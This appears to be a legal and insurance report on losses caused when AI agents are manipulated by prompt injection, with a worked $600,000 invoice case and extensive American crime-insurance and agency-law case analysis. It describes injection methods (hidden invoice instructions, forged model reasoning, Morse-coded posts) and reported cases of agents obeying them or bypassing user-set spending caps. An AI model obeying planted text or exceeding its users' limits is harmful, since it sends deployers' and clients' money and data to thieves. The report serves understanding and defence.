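# Is a manipulated AI agent a compromised system or an erring employee?

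## How an AI agent is talked into causing a loss

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending email or making payments, as well as producing text. Businesses connect agents to mailboxes, accounting systems, customer databases and bank accounts, and give them clerical work that staff used to do. An outsider can sometimes make an agent act against the business that runs it by putting text in an email, invoice or web page that the agent reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent may send money or customer records to a stranger, and somebody then has to bear the loss.

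Who bears the loss depends a good deal on how lawyers and insurers describe what happened. Insurers drafted their policies, and courts developed the law of agency and of torts (civil wrongs), around hacked computers, deceived people and faulty goods. A manipulated agent resembles each of these in some ways. One part of a company's insurance applies if the agent counts as a compromised system. If it counts as an employee who made a mistake, the company may have to claim under another part with a much lower limit, or may have no cover.

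### The agent and the parties around it

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI, defines agents as systems that receive high-level instructions in ordinary language, form plans and act on them with limited or no human oversight. The language model at the centre only produces text. Conventional software around it detects output in a set format, such as a request to look up a supplier or release a payment, carries out the request, and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. This repeats until the task is complete. The software may carry out a bad request without a person reviewing it, whereas a chatbot's user can decide whether to act on a bad answer.

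The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. Often one company builds the model and another builds the product, because many firms that sell agents rent the underlying model. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of deployments run on models from three providers. The deployer is the business that puts an agent to work and gives it access to accounts, data and tools. The user gives the agent its task and is usually one of the deployer's staff or customers. The outsider typically has no password or account with the deployer, but can put text where the agent will read it.

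### Why a model cannot keep instructions apart from what it reads

Before each step, the software around the model builds a single stream of text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any emails, documents or web pages the task has brought in. The model then predicts what comes next in that stream. It is meant to obey some of the text and only consult the rest, but all of it is language, so a sentence in an invoice can be phrased as an order just as easily as a sentence from the finance director.

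In direct prompt injection, the outsider writes to the agent, for instance in a shop's customer-service chat. In indirect prompt injection, the outsider lacks that access and plants text in material that the agent will process later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that line as part of its instructions.

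David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece to warn security staff against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack, someone enters database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by passing the field's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database engine can never interpret them as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or a piece of one). David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

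Developers label each part of a model's input as coming from the developer, the user or an outside source, and they train models to give the labels weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. An experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, helps explain why they fall short. The researchers wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

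They then ran the classifier over a short conversation about gardening, containing a user's messages, the model's replies, and the model's private reasoning before replying. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed the labels and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. So the model's internal representation of who was speaking depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the label.

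The same confusion predicts whether attacks work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This does not establish a cause, but another of their tests comes closer. They wrote attack text that imitated a model's private reasoning, then had it rephrased to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Forged reasoning with an absurd justification (the user is wearing a green shirt, so the request is fine) worked about as often as forged reasoning with a plausible one. "Talked into" is therefore a loose description, at least for this kind of attack, because the models responded to the style of the text, whereas a person who falls for a con usually believes a story.

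### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and staff had given it permission to write to the protected directory where it saved them. That directory also held Tymshare's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records with the notes.

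Hardy asks who is to blame, and the answer is not obvious. The customer had no power to touch the billing file. The operating system enforced its rules correctly. The compiler's code was correct when it was written and, in Hardy's account, became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission. The underlying fault was that the compiler held authority from both the customer and Tymshare and had no way to indicate which authority it was using. Hardy called such a program, whose legitimate powers an outsider gets to misuse, a confused deputy.

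An agent that handles invoices fits the description closely, because it carries the deployer's authority to pay and processes text from people who have no such authority. Hardy's remedy was to replace the compiler's general permission with specific ones, each tied to a single file, so that the program would write the customer's notes only where the customer had a right to write. But David C thinks prompt injection is better understood as the misuse of an "inherently confusable deputy", because nobody can repair the confusion inside the model, and he recommends conventional safeguards that limit what the agent can do. If the developer cannot remove the weakness, and the deployer decides what powers to give the agent, each can blame the other after a loss.

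### The $600,000 invoice

A hypothetical case shows where the law divides. A distributor uses an AI agent to handle its accounts payable. The agent opens emailed invoices, matches them to orders, updates supplier records, and makes payments through the company's online banking with credentials the company gave it for that purpose. An invoice arrives under a regular supplier's name, containing instructions, invisible to a human reader, to use a new bank account for that supplier. The agent changes the bank details and pays out $600,000. The bank processes the payment, which came from its customer with valid credentials. By the time the real supplier asks for its money, the thief has emptied the account.

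The attacker never had a password and installed no software on the distributor's machines. No employee read the invoice before the money left. The distributor had set the agent up to change supplier records and pay suppliers, but the distributor would not have approved either action in this case if anyone had asked.

This is a first-party loss because the $600,000 was the distributor's own. If the deployer were a firm that holds money for its clients, and the agent paid out $600,000 of theirs, the clients would want it back. The loss would then be at least partly a third-party one, meaning a liability to someone else. If the hidden text instead led the agent to send customer records to an outside address, no money would move, but the deployer would face the first-party cost of investigating the breach and notifying people, as well as third-party claims from the customers.

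### What has happened so far

Fraudsters have already tried something close to the invented case. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes an email campaign that the email-security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company and mostly went to financial controllers. To a human reader they looked like ordinary invoice fraud, with a fake chain of earlier replies and a discount about to expire. They also contained invisible instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the invoice to what looked like the target's own accounts-payable address. In Sublime Security's tests, some models never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised an attack and recommended reporting it. Trent does not mention any losses from the campaign.

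Others have seen similar attempts. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants (Mascellino, October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Another security company, Zscaler, discovered websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

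The clearest case of real money leaving an account happened on 4 May 2026 and involved two AI systems. Grok is the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, and Bankrbot is a service that carries out cryptocurrency transfers on instructions posted there. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the events from posts and the public transaction record. Someone had identified a membership token in a wallet linked to Grok's account that reportedly expanded what the wallet could do. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it in a public reply, producing a plain instruction addressed to Bankrbot, and Bankrbot sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000. Bankr's developer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the rest was still under discussion.

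Some of this is uncertain because the attacker's post is gone and CryptoSlate could not examine it. But Bankr's developer gave two details that bear on fault. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, to stop one model from injecting prompts into another, but a rewrite of the agent left the rule out. The developer also said that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet, and that staff at Bankr and xAI did not.

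Three accounts of the same transfer describe it differently, and a lawyer could base a different claim on each. CryptoSlate considers the case strongest as an example of a control failure, in which a model's output was given too much authority. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an international incident monitor, attributes the harm to the AI system's "malfunction", which is closer to the language of defective products. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists Bankr as both an alleged developer and an alleged deployer.

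Better-known examples are demonstrations. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it could send confidential material from the company's files to the attacker without anyone clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, present it as the first real-world exploit of its kind in a product already on sale. By their own timeline, though, researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and privately told Microsoft, which fixed it in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June, with no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. EchoLeak therefore shows that the records variant is technically possible, but it is not an example of an actual loss.

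In a test at bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, Vissers and Van hamme put their own text in the description field of a €0.02 bank transfer (*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, 2026). When the recipient asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a convincing phishing message. This account comes from the security firm that did the work, which sells such services. In November, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported on tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed policies that users had set and lifted their own spending caps.

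Attempts are common enough that several security companies have found them independently, but confirmed losses remain rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) counted only a handful of confirmed victims as of May. The true number may be higher, because a company whose agent paid a false invoice has little reason to publicise it and could easily record it as ordinary invoice fraud without looking for hidden text.

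### Where the loss might fall

A business in the distributor's position would start with its insurance. A crime policy covers theft and fraud, usually under separately defined covers with their own limits. Its computer-fraud cover pays when someone fraudulently uses or alters a computer to take money. Social-engineering cover pays when someone tricks a person into sending money. It may be part of a crime policy or a cyber policy, and it usually has a low limit. A cyber policy covers security failures and data breaches, including response costs, business interruption and liability to others. Errors-and-omissions insurance covers clients' claims that a professional service or a piece of technology failed them. General liability insurance mainly covers bodily injury and damage to other people's property.

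Few of these policies mention AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use the term "silent AI exposure" for losses involving AI that may fall under policies that neither name nor exclude AI. They point out that the same loss can now be described as a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or a crime, and that each description leads to a different policy. Trout and colleagues believe that most of insurers' exposure to agents is silent and that insurers have not priced it.

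There are four ways to understand the agent, and the choice of policy depends on which one applies. The agent may be a compromised system, in which the outsider's text played the same role as malicious code in a conventional hack. It may be an erring employee, who had the authority to pay and was fooled into using it, so the deployer is responsible for the mistake as an employer would be. It may be a defective product, in which case the developer should pay for the loss because it could have designed the agent more safely. Or it may be a tool, in which case the payment was the deployer's own act, as if someone in the accounts department had entered it by hand.

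No known court ruling decides whether any insurance policy covers a loss from prompt injection. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Their example of contested wording is whether prompt injection of a working model counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". They relied on what insurers publish about their products, so their comparison cannot predict how a particular claim would turn out. The closest guide to that is the case law on older frauds, in which thieves used email and telephones to get money out of companies whose computers were working as designed.

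## The agent as a compromised system under crime insurance

The distributor that lost $600,000 would do best if its insurer accepted that a thief had hacked its computers, because computer-fraud cover usually has a higher limit than social-engineering cover.

One argument for treating the agent as a compromised system is that the hidden text worked like malicious code. Nobody in the accounts department could see it, so the thief cannot have meant it to persuade them. It was meant to change what the software did next. As in SQL injection, the thief put a command where the system expected data, and the system carried it out. If the thief had used a virus to replace the bank details in the supplier file, the money would have left in much the same way, and most people would readily call that a hack. The experiments by Ye and colleagues also support the comparison, because if the style of planted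 text matters more than its plausibility, the attack looks more like a technical exploit than a convincing lie.

The insurer would answer that the thief never got into the system. Nobody stole a password, rewrote the agent's code or widened its permissions. The distributor set up the mailbox to receive outside invoices and the agent to act on them. On this view, the system worked as configured, and the only thing wrong was a false document.

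Courts choose between these descriptions by reading the wording of a particular policy under the law of a particular state. If the wording is ambiguous, they generally favour the policyholder, because the insurer wrote it.

### Two kinds of wording

Two wordings recur in American crime policies. The first, called the entry wording here, covers loss from a fraudulent "entry of Data into" a computer system or a fraudulent "change to Data elements or program logic of" one. The second, the use wording, covers loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer" to cause a fraudulent transfer of money. Under the entry wording, the fraudulent entry or change must occur in a computer system that the policy covers. A policyholder can read the use wording to include the thief's own laptop.

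A company's policy wording may depend on when it bought the policy and from whom. The Insurance Services Office's *Commercial Crime Policy* (2021), a standard form for American insurers, uses a version of the entry wording, covering loss "resulting directly from a fraudulent" entry.

### The early decisions went to the insurers

The leading case on the entry wording is the New York Court of Appeals' *Universal Am. Corp. v Nat'l Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA* (2015). Universal American, a health insurer, offered private alternatives to Medicare. Doctors and other providers submitted claims directly into its computer system, which approved and paid the great majority automatically. Fraudsters claimed for treatment that never took place, and the company lost more than $18 million. Its own policy covered loss from a "fraudulent" entry or change of electronic data, up to $10 million for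 a single loss.

Universal American argued that entering false data is a fraudulent entry. The judges rejected this largely on grammar. They read "fraudulent" as describing the act of entering, so the policy covered people who gained access dishonestly. A provider with permission to submit claims had not done that, even if the claims were false. The judges also reasoned that the parties would not have excluded fraudulent documents used as source material for electronic data if they had meant to cover false content. This argument seems weaker, since an exclusion normally removes something the policy would otherwise cover.

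The Universal American ruling is the best precedent for an insurer facing a claim over an AI agent. The company's system also paid out on false documents with no human involved, and the judges still did not treat the false statements as a hack. They did not need to decide whether a machine can be deceived, which is unsettled in criminal law.

The Fifth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, considered the "use" wording in *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016). Apache, an oil company, received a phone call from someone who claimed to represent its supplier Petrofac and wanted future payments to go to a new account. An employee asked for the request on letterhead. A week later, a letter arrived by email from an address ending in petrofacltd.com, though the supplier's real addresses ended in petrofac.com. One employee called the number on the letter to check it,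 another approved the change, and Apache sent about $7 million to the criminals. Apache put its loss after recoveries at about $2.4 million.

The judges, applying Texas law, held that the loss did not result directly from the use of a computer. They called the email "merely incidental" to a payment that Apache's own staff had authorised after checking the request badly. Because almost every fraud now involves an email, they thought Apache's reading would turn computer-fraud cover into cover for fraud in general. They added that Apache made the transfers because it owed money on genuine invoices. The decision is unpublished, so under that court's rules it is precedent only in limited circumstances.

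### In 2018 the courts divided

Medidata, which provides online services for clinical trials, lost $4.77 million to someone posing as its president. The impostor emailed an accounts-payable employee about a confidential acquisition and told her to follow the instructions of a lawyer, who then telephoned her. The impostor later emailed her and two senior colleagues to request a payment, and they arranged it.

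The trial court's decision in *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co.* (S.D.N.Y. 2017) explains the trick. An email has one sender's address on its electronic envelope and another inside the message. The thief's code made the two differ. Medidata's Gmail system matched the address inside the message to its list of contacts and added the president's name and photograph.

Federal, the insurer, had denied the claim under the entry wording. It argued that the inbox was open to email from any member of the public, so the entry of these emails was authorised. It also argued that the system had filled in the sender's details "in the normal manner", so the thief had changed nothing in it. Both arguments would also fit a dispute over an AI agent.

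Both arguments failed in *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018). The Second Circuit found an entry of data because the thief had introduced spoofing code into the email system, and a change to a data element because the code altered how the system displayed the sender. The judges distinguished the case from *Universal American* because Medidata's thief had attacked the email system itself, whereas computers were involved in *Universal American* only because the company processed claims on them instead of on paper.

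The Second Circuit followed New York decisions that equate "direct loss" with proximate cause. Under that test, roughly, a loss is direct if it followed naturally from an event and nothing independent broke the connection. The court held that the employees who sent the money had not broken it, because they believed they were acting on their president's orders. The ruling is a summary order, which has no precedential effect.

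The Sixth Circuit decided *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2018) a week later. The policyholder, a Michigan manufacturer, paid about $834,000 to someone impersonating its Chinese supplier. The impostor had intercepted an email and then asked for payment into new accounts. The company's treasurer typed the details into the bank's website, and a colleague approved each payment. The company had no procedure for verifying new bank details.

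Travelers' policy covered the use of "any computer" to fraudulently cause a transfer. Travelers argued that computer fraud means hacking or something like it, but the judges replied that it could have written a narrower definition, and gave Universal American's policy as an example. Travelers also argued that the manufacturer lost nothing at the moment of payment, since it owed the supplier that money anyway. The judges answered that if Alex owes Blair five dollars and Casey snatches the note as Alex hands it over, Alex has obviously lost five dollars.

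They also found the loss direct, even if "direct" means immediate. The staff had checked, entered and approved the payments, but the emails induced them to do so. Travelers (2018) then asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision created confusion about whether proximate cause, a test from tort law, applied to crime policies, and to which parts of them. Insurers care about this because "directly" is the main word in these policies that limits how far back in a chain of events the cause of a covered loss can be.

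The case that most clearly involved manipulating a machine had the opposite outcome. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Interactive Communications International, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Co* (2018), the policyholder, InComm, sold vouchers that customers could load onto debit cards by calling an automated telephone system. Fraudsters discovered that if they made two calls at once, one call would redeem a voucher and the other would reset it as unused. Over seven months the system processed 25,553 fraudulent redemptions of 1,988 vouchers. InComm claimed $10.7 million under the use wording.

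The Eleventh Circuit disagreed with the trial judge, who had ruled that the callers used telephones and not a computer. It held that they had used the eight computers that ran the telephone system, whether or not they knew it. InComm still lost, because the judges held that one thing results directly from another only if it follows "straightaway, immediately, and without any intervention or interruption".

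InComm's loss happened in four steps. A caller redeemed a voucher twice, InComm sent matching funds to an account at the bank that issued the card, the cardholder bought something, and the bank paid the shop. InComm could still protect the money until the last step, and once did so by blocking cards linked to $1.9 million. The judges therefore decided that the loss occurred at the last step, which might come days or years after the fraud. This decision is also unpublished.

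Fraudsters got employees of Aqua Star, a subsidiary of a fisheries company, to change account details and send four payments. LexBlog's *Ninth Circuit Finds Exclusion Bars Coverage for Social Engineering Scheme* (2018) puts the loss at $700,000. In *Aqua Star (USA) Corp. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, the Ninth Circuit assumed that the computer-fraud cover applied but found for the insurer, because the policy excluded loss from data input "by a natural person having the authority to enter" the company's system, and the employees had that authority.

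American Tooling's policy contained the same exclusion, and three months later the Sixth Circuit refused to apply it. The policy's definition of "Electronic Data" left out instructions to a computer, and the court treated the payment details typed into the bank's website as instructions. The Ninth Circuit had not discussed the definition.

### Starting a payment and authorising it

In 2022 the Ninth Circuit considered computer fraud again, this time to decide what "directly" means, in *Ernst and Haas Management Company, Inc. v. Hiscox, Inc*. An accounts clerk at a Californian property management company paid two false invoices, for $50,000 and $150,000, on emailed instructions that seemed to come from the firm's founder. She became suspicious of a third, for $470,000, and asked him about it.

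The policy had the use wording. The trial judge had dismissed the case, reasoning that the clerk authorised the transfers when she sent them. The appeals judges thought this circular, because it would mean the fraud became authorised the moment it succeeded. They held that starting a wire transfer is not the same as authorising a payment, and they agreed with the Sixth Circuit that nothing had intervened between the fraud and the loss. They revived the firm's claim based on the facts it alleged, without deciding whether those facts were true. The Surety & Fidelity Association of America, a trade group, warned that the ruling expanded fraud coverage, but the full court declined to reconsider it in March 2022, according to Law360's *Ernst & Haas Management Co. v. Hiscox, Inc., et al*.

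This reasoning helps the distributor. It had given its agent the power to start payments, but no one there had authorised a payment to a thief. If the policy also includes social-engineering cover, as in the SJ Computers case, the insurer can further argue that the loss belongs under that smaller cover.

### Planted text under the entry wording

An invoice that arrives by email is an entry of data under almost any definition. Medidata's policy, for example, defined data as any "representation of information". The distributor will find it harder to show that the entry was fraudulent in the New York sense.

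The insurer would compare the invoice to the false medical claims in Universal American. The invoice came through the channel the distributor had set up for invoices, contained false information about who should be paid, and led software to pay automatically. The distributor might object that the thief was an impostor, not an authorised user. But some of the fraudsters in Universal American were also impostors. The Southern District of New York quotes the trial judge's finding that some had obtained provider numbers for fictitious providers and others had fraudulently taken the numbers of real ones. The courts still treated the claims as the work of authorised users.

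The Second Circuit's comparison with paper gives the distributor a good answer. A false medical claim could fool a clerk who read it on paper. If the distributor had printed the $600,000 invoice, the invisible instructions would have disappeared, and a clerk would have paid the supplier's usual account. The fraud worked only because a computer processed the text. Medidata's inbox also accepted email from anyone, and its insurer still lost. Even the trial judge in Universal American thought the policy would cover a virus, which can arrive in an ordinary email.

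If the invoice had carried a visible notice of new bank details and the agent had accepted it, the paper comparison would favour the insurer, because the same notice might have fooled a clerk. Two thefts of $600,000 through the same agent could therefore have different outcomes, depending on whether the thief wrote a command or a false statement. Some attacks contain both, including the emails that Sublime Security observed in October.

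The words about changes to a system are harder to apply. The thief did not change "program logic" in any obvious sense, since the model and the software around it were the same before and after the payment. The planted text was only added to the text that the model was processing for that task. A court might accept that this text controlled the agent as program logic controls older software, but that would extend the meaning of the words. The bank details in the supplier file fit the wording about changed data elements more literally, but the insurer would say that the agent made the change and had permission to make it. The distributor could borrow the reasoning in Ernst and Haas that permission to carry out a step does not authorise the fraud behind it, though the judges there were interpreting the use wording.

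Coverage may also depend on whose computer the text entered. Universal American's policy covered only its "proprietary" system, and American Tooling's defined a computer system partly by the policyholder's "direct operational control". A distributor that rents its agent may be running it on the developer's servers. Medidata avoided this problem because its policy included systems that the company merely "utilized", and nobody disputed that its Gmail service counted.

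A hidden command seems closer to Medidata's spoofing code than to Universal American's false claims, because both exploit how a machine handles its input. But a policyholder could not rely on that comparison, because Universal American is a decision of New York's highest court, while the appeal ruling for Medidata is not binding precedent. Cyber policies raise a similar dispute over the phrase "unauthorized access".

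### "Directly" when no employee takes part

The distributor has a stronger case under the use wording. The thief used a computer to send the invoice and, on InComm's reasoning, also used the distributor's own computers by feeding them input that produced the payment.

Most of the facts that defeated Apache's claim are missing here. No employee made a careless confirmation call and no supervisor approved the change, so the insurer cannot say that a voluntary human decision came between the email and the loss. The computer was not incidental either, since text addressed to software has no effect unless software acts on it. The insurer could still argue, as in Apache, that the distributor paid because it owed the supplier money for a genuine order. The Sixth Circuit's story about the five-dollar note convincingly answers this argument, but a court applying Texas law would not have to follow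 it.

InComm shows that removing the human does not always secure coverage, because no person was deceived on the telephone in that case and the policyholder still lost. Its test depends on how soon the money could no longer be recovered. If the agent reads the invoice, changes the bank details and pays within a few minutes, and the bank sends the money to the thief's account, the loss is about as immediate as a loss can be. The Sixth Circuit read InComm as suggesting that the loss would have been direct if the policyholder's own transfer had been the point of no return.

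The result is less certain if the agent changes the supplier's details on the first of the month and the payment goes out on the thirtieth. The distributor would have kept control of its money for four weeks and could have stopped the payment. American Tooling's approach would still help the distributor, because the planted text set off every step, but a court that followed InComm might hold the delay against it. The distributor's claim would be weaker still if the agent had paid into an intermediary's account from which the distributor could recall the funds, because those facts would be close to InComm's.

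An insurer might also argue that the agent broke the chain of causation, because the model processed the invoice and selected an action much as a clerk would. The judges in Medidata, American Tooling and Ernst and Haas did not let even a deceived person break that chain, so they would be unlikely to let software break it. It would also be awkward for an insurer to make this argument while describing the agent as just a computer working normally.

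The position changes if the agent pays out clients' money. The Southern District of New York discusses Taylor & Lieberman, an accounting firm that wired a client's funds on a thief's emailed instructions and later sought to recover the client's loss from its insurer. The firm lost, partly because the thief had stolen from the client and not from the firm. The trial judge indicated that the firm would have had a better claim if a hacker had taken the money from its own account, such as an escrow account.

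Some insurers write the human's role into the policy. Tokio Marine HCC's *Computer Crime Policy* has one cover for transfers made by the policyholder's computer "with no action, authorization or intervention by an Employee", and another for transfers that an employee initiates in good faith. The distributor's agent easily satisfies the quoted words, and the absence of an employee helps the distributor prove causation. But the first cover also requires an unauthorised entry of data or programs by "a hacker, interloper or virus". The employee's absence does little to prove such an entry, so the distributor must again argue about Universal American.

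Crime policies often also include funds-transfer cover, for fraudulent instructions sent to a bank. Medidata's policy covered instructions given without the company's "knowledge or consent". The Southern District of New York allowed the claim under this cover too, even though an employee had willingly made the transfer, because the thief had obtained the company's consent by a trick. The appeals court did not decide this question. No person at the distributor knew about the fraudulent change of account, so lack of knowledge should be easier to show there, unless a court treats what the agent processed as the company's own knowledge.

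### Exclusions written for people

The exclusion that defeated Aqua Star's claim applies to input by a "natural person", meaning a human being, so on its plain words it does not apply to an agent acting alone. Insurers can probably still apply it in some cases by relying on its phrase "directly or indirectly". If an employee forwards the invoice to the agent or clicks to approve the payment, the insurer can argue that a person's input contributed to the loss. A company that takes the sensible precaution of requiring human approval for every payment might then lose cover that it would have had if the agent had worked unsupervised.

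American Tooling's policy also excluded loss from fraudulent documents "used as source documentation in the preparation of Electronic Data", and this exclusion did not mention natural persons. An agent that copies an account number from an invoice into a supplier file does something very similar. The Sixth Circuit found the exclusion inapplicable because the treasurer had typed instructions to a bank and had not prepared electronic data as the policy defined it. A supplier record is harder to describe as an instruction, and the definition also mentioned information "stored on electronic processing media for use by a Computer Program". The distributor would have to argue that the hidden text was never source documentation, because the agent obeyed it as a command instead of recording it as a fact. That argument is easier to make for the words telling the agent to switch accounts than for the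 account number.

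## The agent as an erring employee in agency law

The $600,000 payment also looks like an ordinary mistake at work. The distributor gave the agent a clerk's job, a thief fooled it, and it paid the wrong account. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with clerks who make this mistake. Agency law matters most when the lost money or records belonged to someone other than the deployer, because employers often have to compensate outsiders for harm their staff cause.

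### Why the deployer resembles an employer

A deployer does most of what an employer does. It chooses the agent, sets its tasks, gives it access to a bank account and keeps the savings on wages. It can also withdraw the tasks or the access. A client whose money the agent sends to a thief had no part in these decisions and may not know that software was handling the account.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the people behind an AI system should be strictly liable for the harm it does, meaning they should pay even if they took reasonable care. An AI agent has no money, so its victims can recover only from the people behind it, who are usually better able than the victims to monitor the agent and insure against its mistakes. Lior prefers strict liability to a negligence rule because of its effect on how much people use AI. A careful deployer pays nothing under negligence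 for the losses that still occur, however many payments it lets the agent make, whereas strict liability gives it a reason to consider whether the agent should be making all of them.

Ayres and Balkin add in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent. Suppose two firms hold money for clients. One uses a clerk to make payments, the other uses an AI agent, and the same false invoice fools both the clerk and the agent. It would be odd if the second firm's clients recovered less because their firm used an AI agent instead of a clerk.

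In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot without calling the chatbot an employee. But agency law has its own conditions, and a company does not meet them just by generally resembling an employer.

### The clerk who falls for a false invoice

American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and academics. Under its definition, agency arises when two people, a principal and an agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. In this report, "legal agent" means an agent in this sense, as distinct from a software agent. An employee is a legal agent whose employer controls how the work is done as well as what it should achieve.

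Suppose a human clerk at the distributor opens an invoice with a visible notice of new bank details, believes it, and pays $600,000.

Whether the clerk had *actual authority* depends on what she reasonably believed her employer wanted, given what it had told her. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a legal agent told to send a document overnight for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. Choosing a $95 courier over the $75 postal service would probably be within the agent's authority, because instructions always leave something to judgment. Spending $150 would exceed that authority, and the agent might have to repay the extra $50. If the distributor had told its clerk to update bank details whenever a supplier sent a notice, she probably had actual authority to pay, even though the distributor did not want to pay a thief. If it had told her to telephone the supplier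 first and she did not, she had no actual authority to pay.

*Apparent authority* protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something a principal did, that someone has authority to act for that principal. The distributor gave its clerk the online-banking credentials, so the bank could reasonably treat her instruction as the distributor's. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most business wire transfers, has its own rules on security procedures, but it also binds customers to payment orders that agency law attributes to them. The thief cannot rely on apparent authority, since he knows the truth.

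The real supplier can still demand its money, because the thief had no authority to collect it. To avoid paying twice, the distributor would have to show that the supplier had done something to make the thief look like its representative, or find another defence.

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An employee is within that scope when she does assigned work or follows a course of conduct that the employer controls. She is outside it when she acts independently and does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A clerk who falls for a fraud stays within the scope, because paying invoices is her job and she thinks she is doing it. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court refused in 2020 to hold the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for an auditor who put the payroll data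 of nearly 100,000 colleagues online because of a personal grudge.

The clerk must also have committed a tort, which in a case like this usually means negligence. A clerk who is fooled is negligent only if a reasonably careful clerk would not have been. The crime-insurance cases were about coverage and did not decide this question, but their facts show how much care employees take can vary. At Apache, an employee checked the change of bank details by calling the number on the fraudulent letter, which a careful clerk would not do. A clerk who called the number already in the supplier file, and reached an accomplice because the thief had diverted the line, would have a good defence. If it succeeded, her employer would not be liable for negligence on her part. Some torts do not require carelessness, though. Someone who hands another person's property to a thief in good faith may still commit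 conversion, the tort of wrongly dealing with someone else's property. American courts apply conversion to money if the claimant can identify the particular fund.

An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising staff. American Tooling had no procedure for verifying new bank details. If a company without such a procedure lost a client's money, the client would probably criticise the company more than the clerk.

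Finally, a principal can *ratify* an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, and is then bound as if it had authorised the act from the start. The principal must know the important facts when it ratifies. A distributor that tells its supplier "we paid you on Tuesday", before anyone has discovered the fraud, has therefore not ratified a payment to a thief. Ratification matters more when an agent makes an unwise purchase and the company keeps the goods.

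None of these rules lets the distributor recover its own $600,000. It could sue a careless clerk for breaching her duty of care, but few clerks could pay such a sum, and an AI agent has no assets. Under the employee analogy, the deployer therefore bears a first-party loss unless it can recover from the thief, an insurer or the developer.

### A legal agent has to be a person

The Restatement does not count software as a legal agent. Its official commentary, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which is much closer to treating the agent as a tool. Kolt considers this the apparent consensus, but notes that the commentary qualifies its position with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support, although several scholars had already argued the opposite. Some of them thought the law should treat a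 computer like a human agent when the principal uses it like one. Kolt suggests that agency could be a matter of degree, and that the case for applying it is stronger for more autonomous systems.

Consent is one obstacle. Riedl and Desai point out that a legal agent agrees to work under the principal's control, and software does not agree to anything. Lior replies that the law requires no rigid formalities to create an agency relationship, so switching the system on is enough. This stretches the definition, but consent matters less to an outsider who wants compensation, because it mainly explains why the legal agent owes duties to the principal, and nobody expects to enforce those duties against a program.

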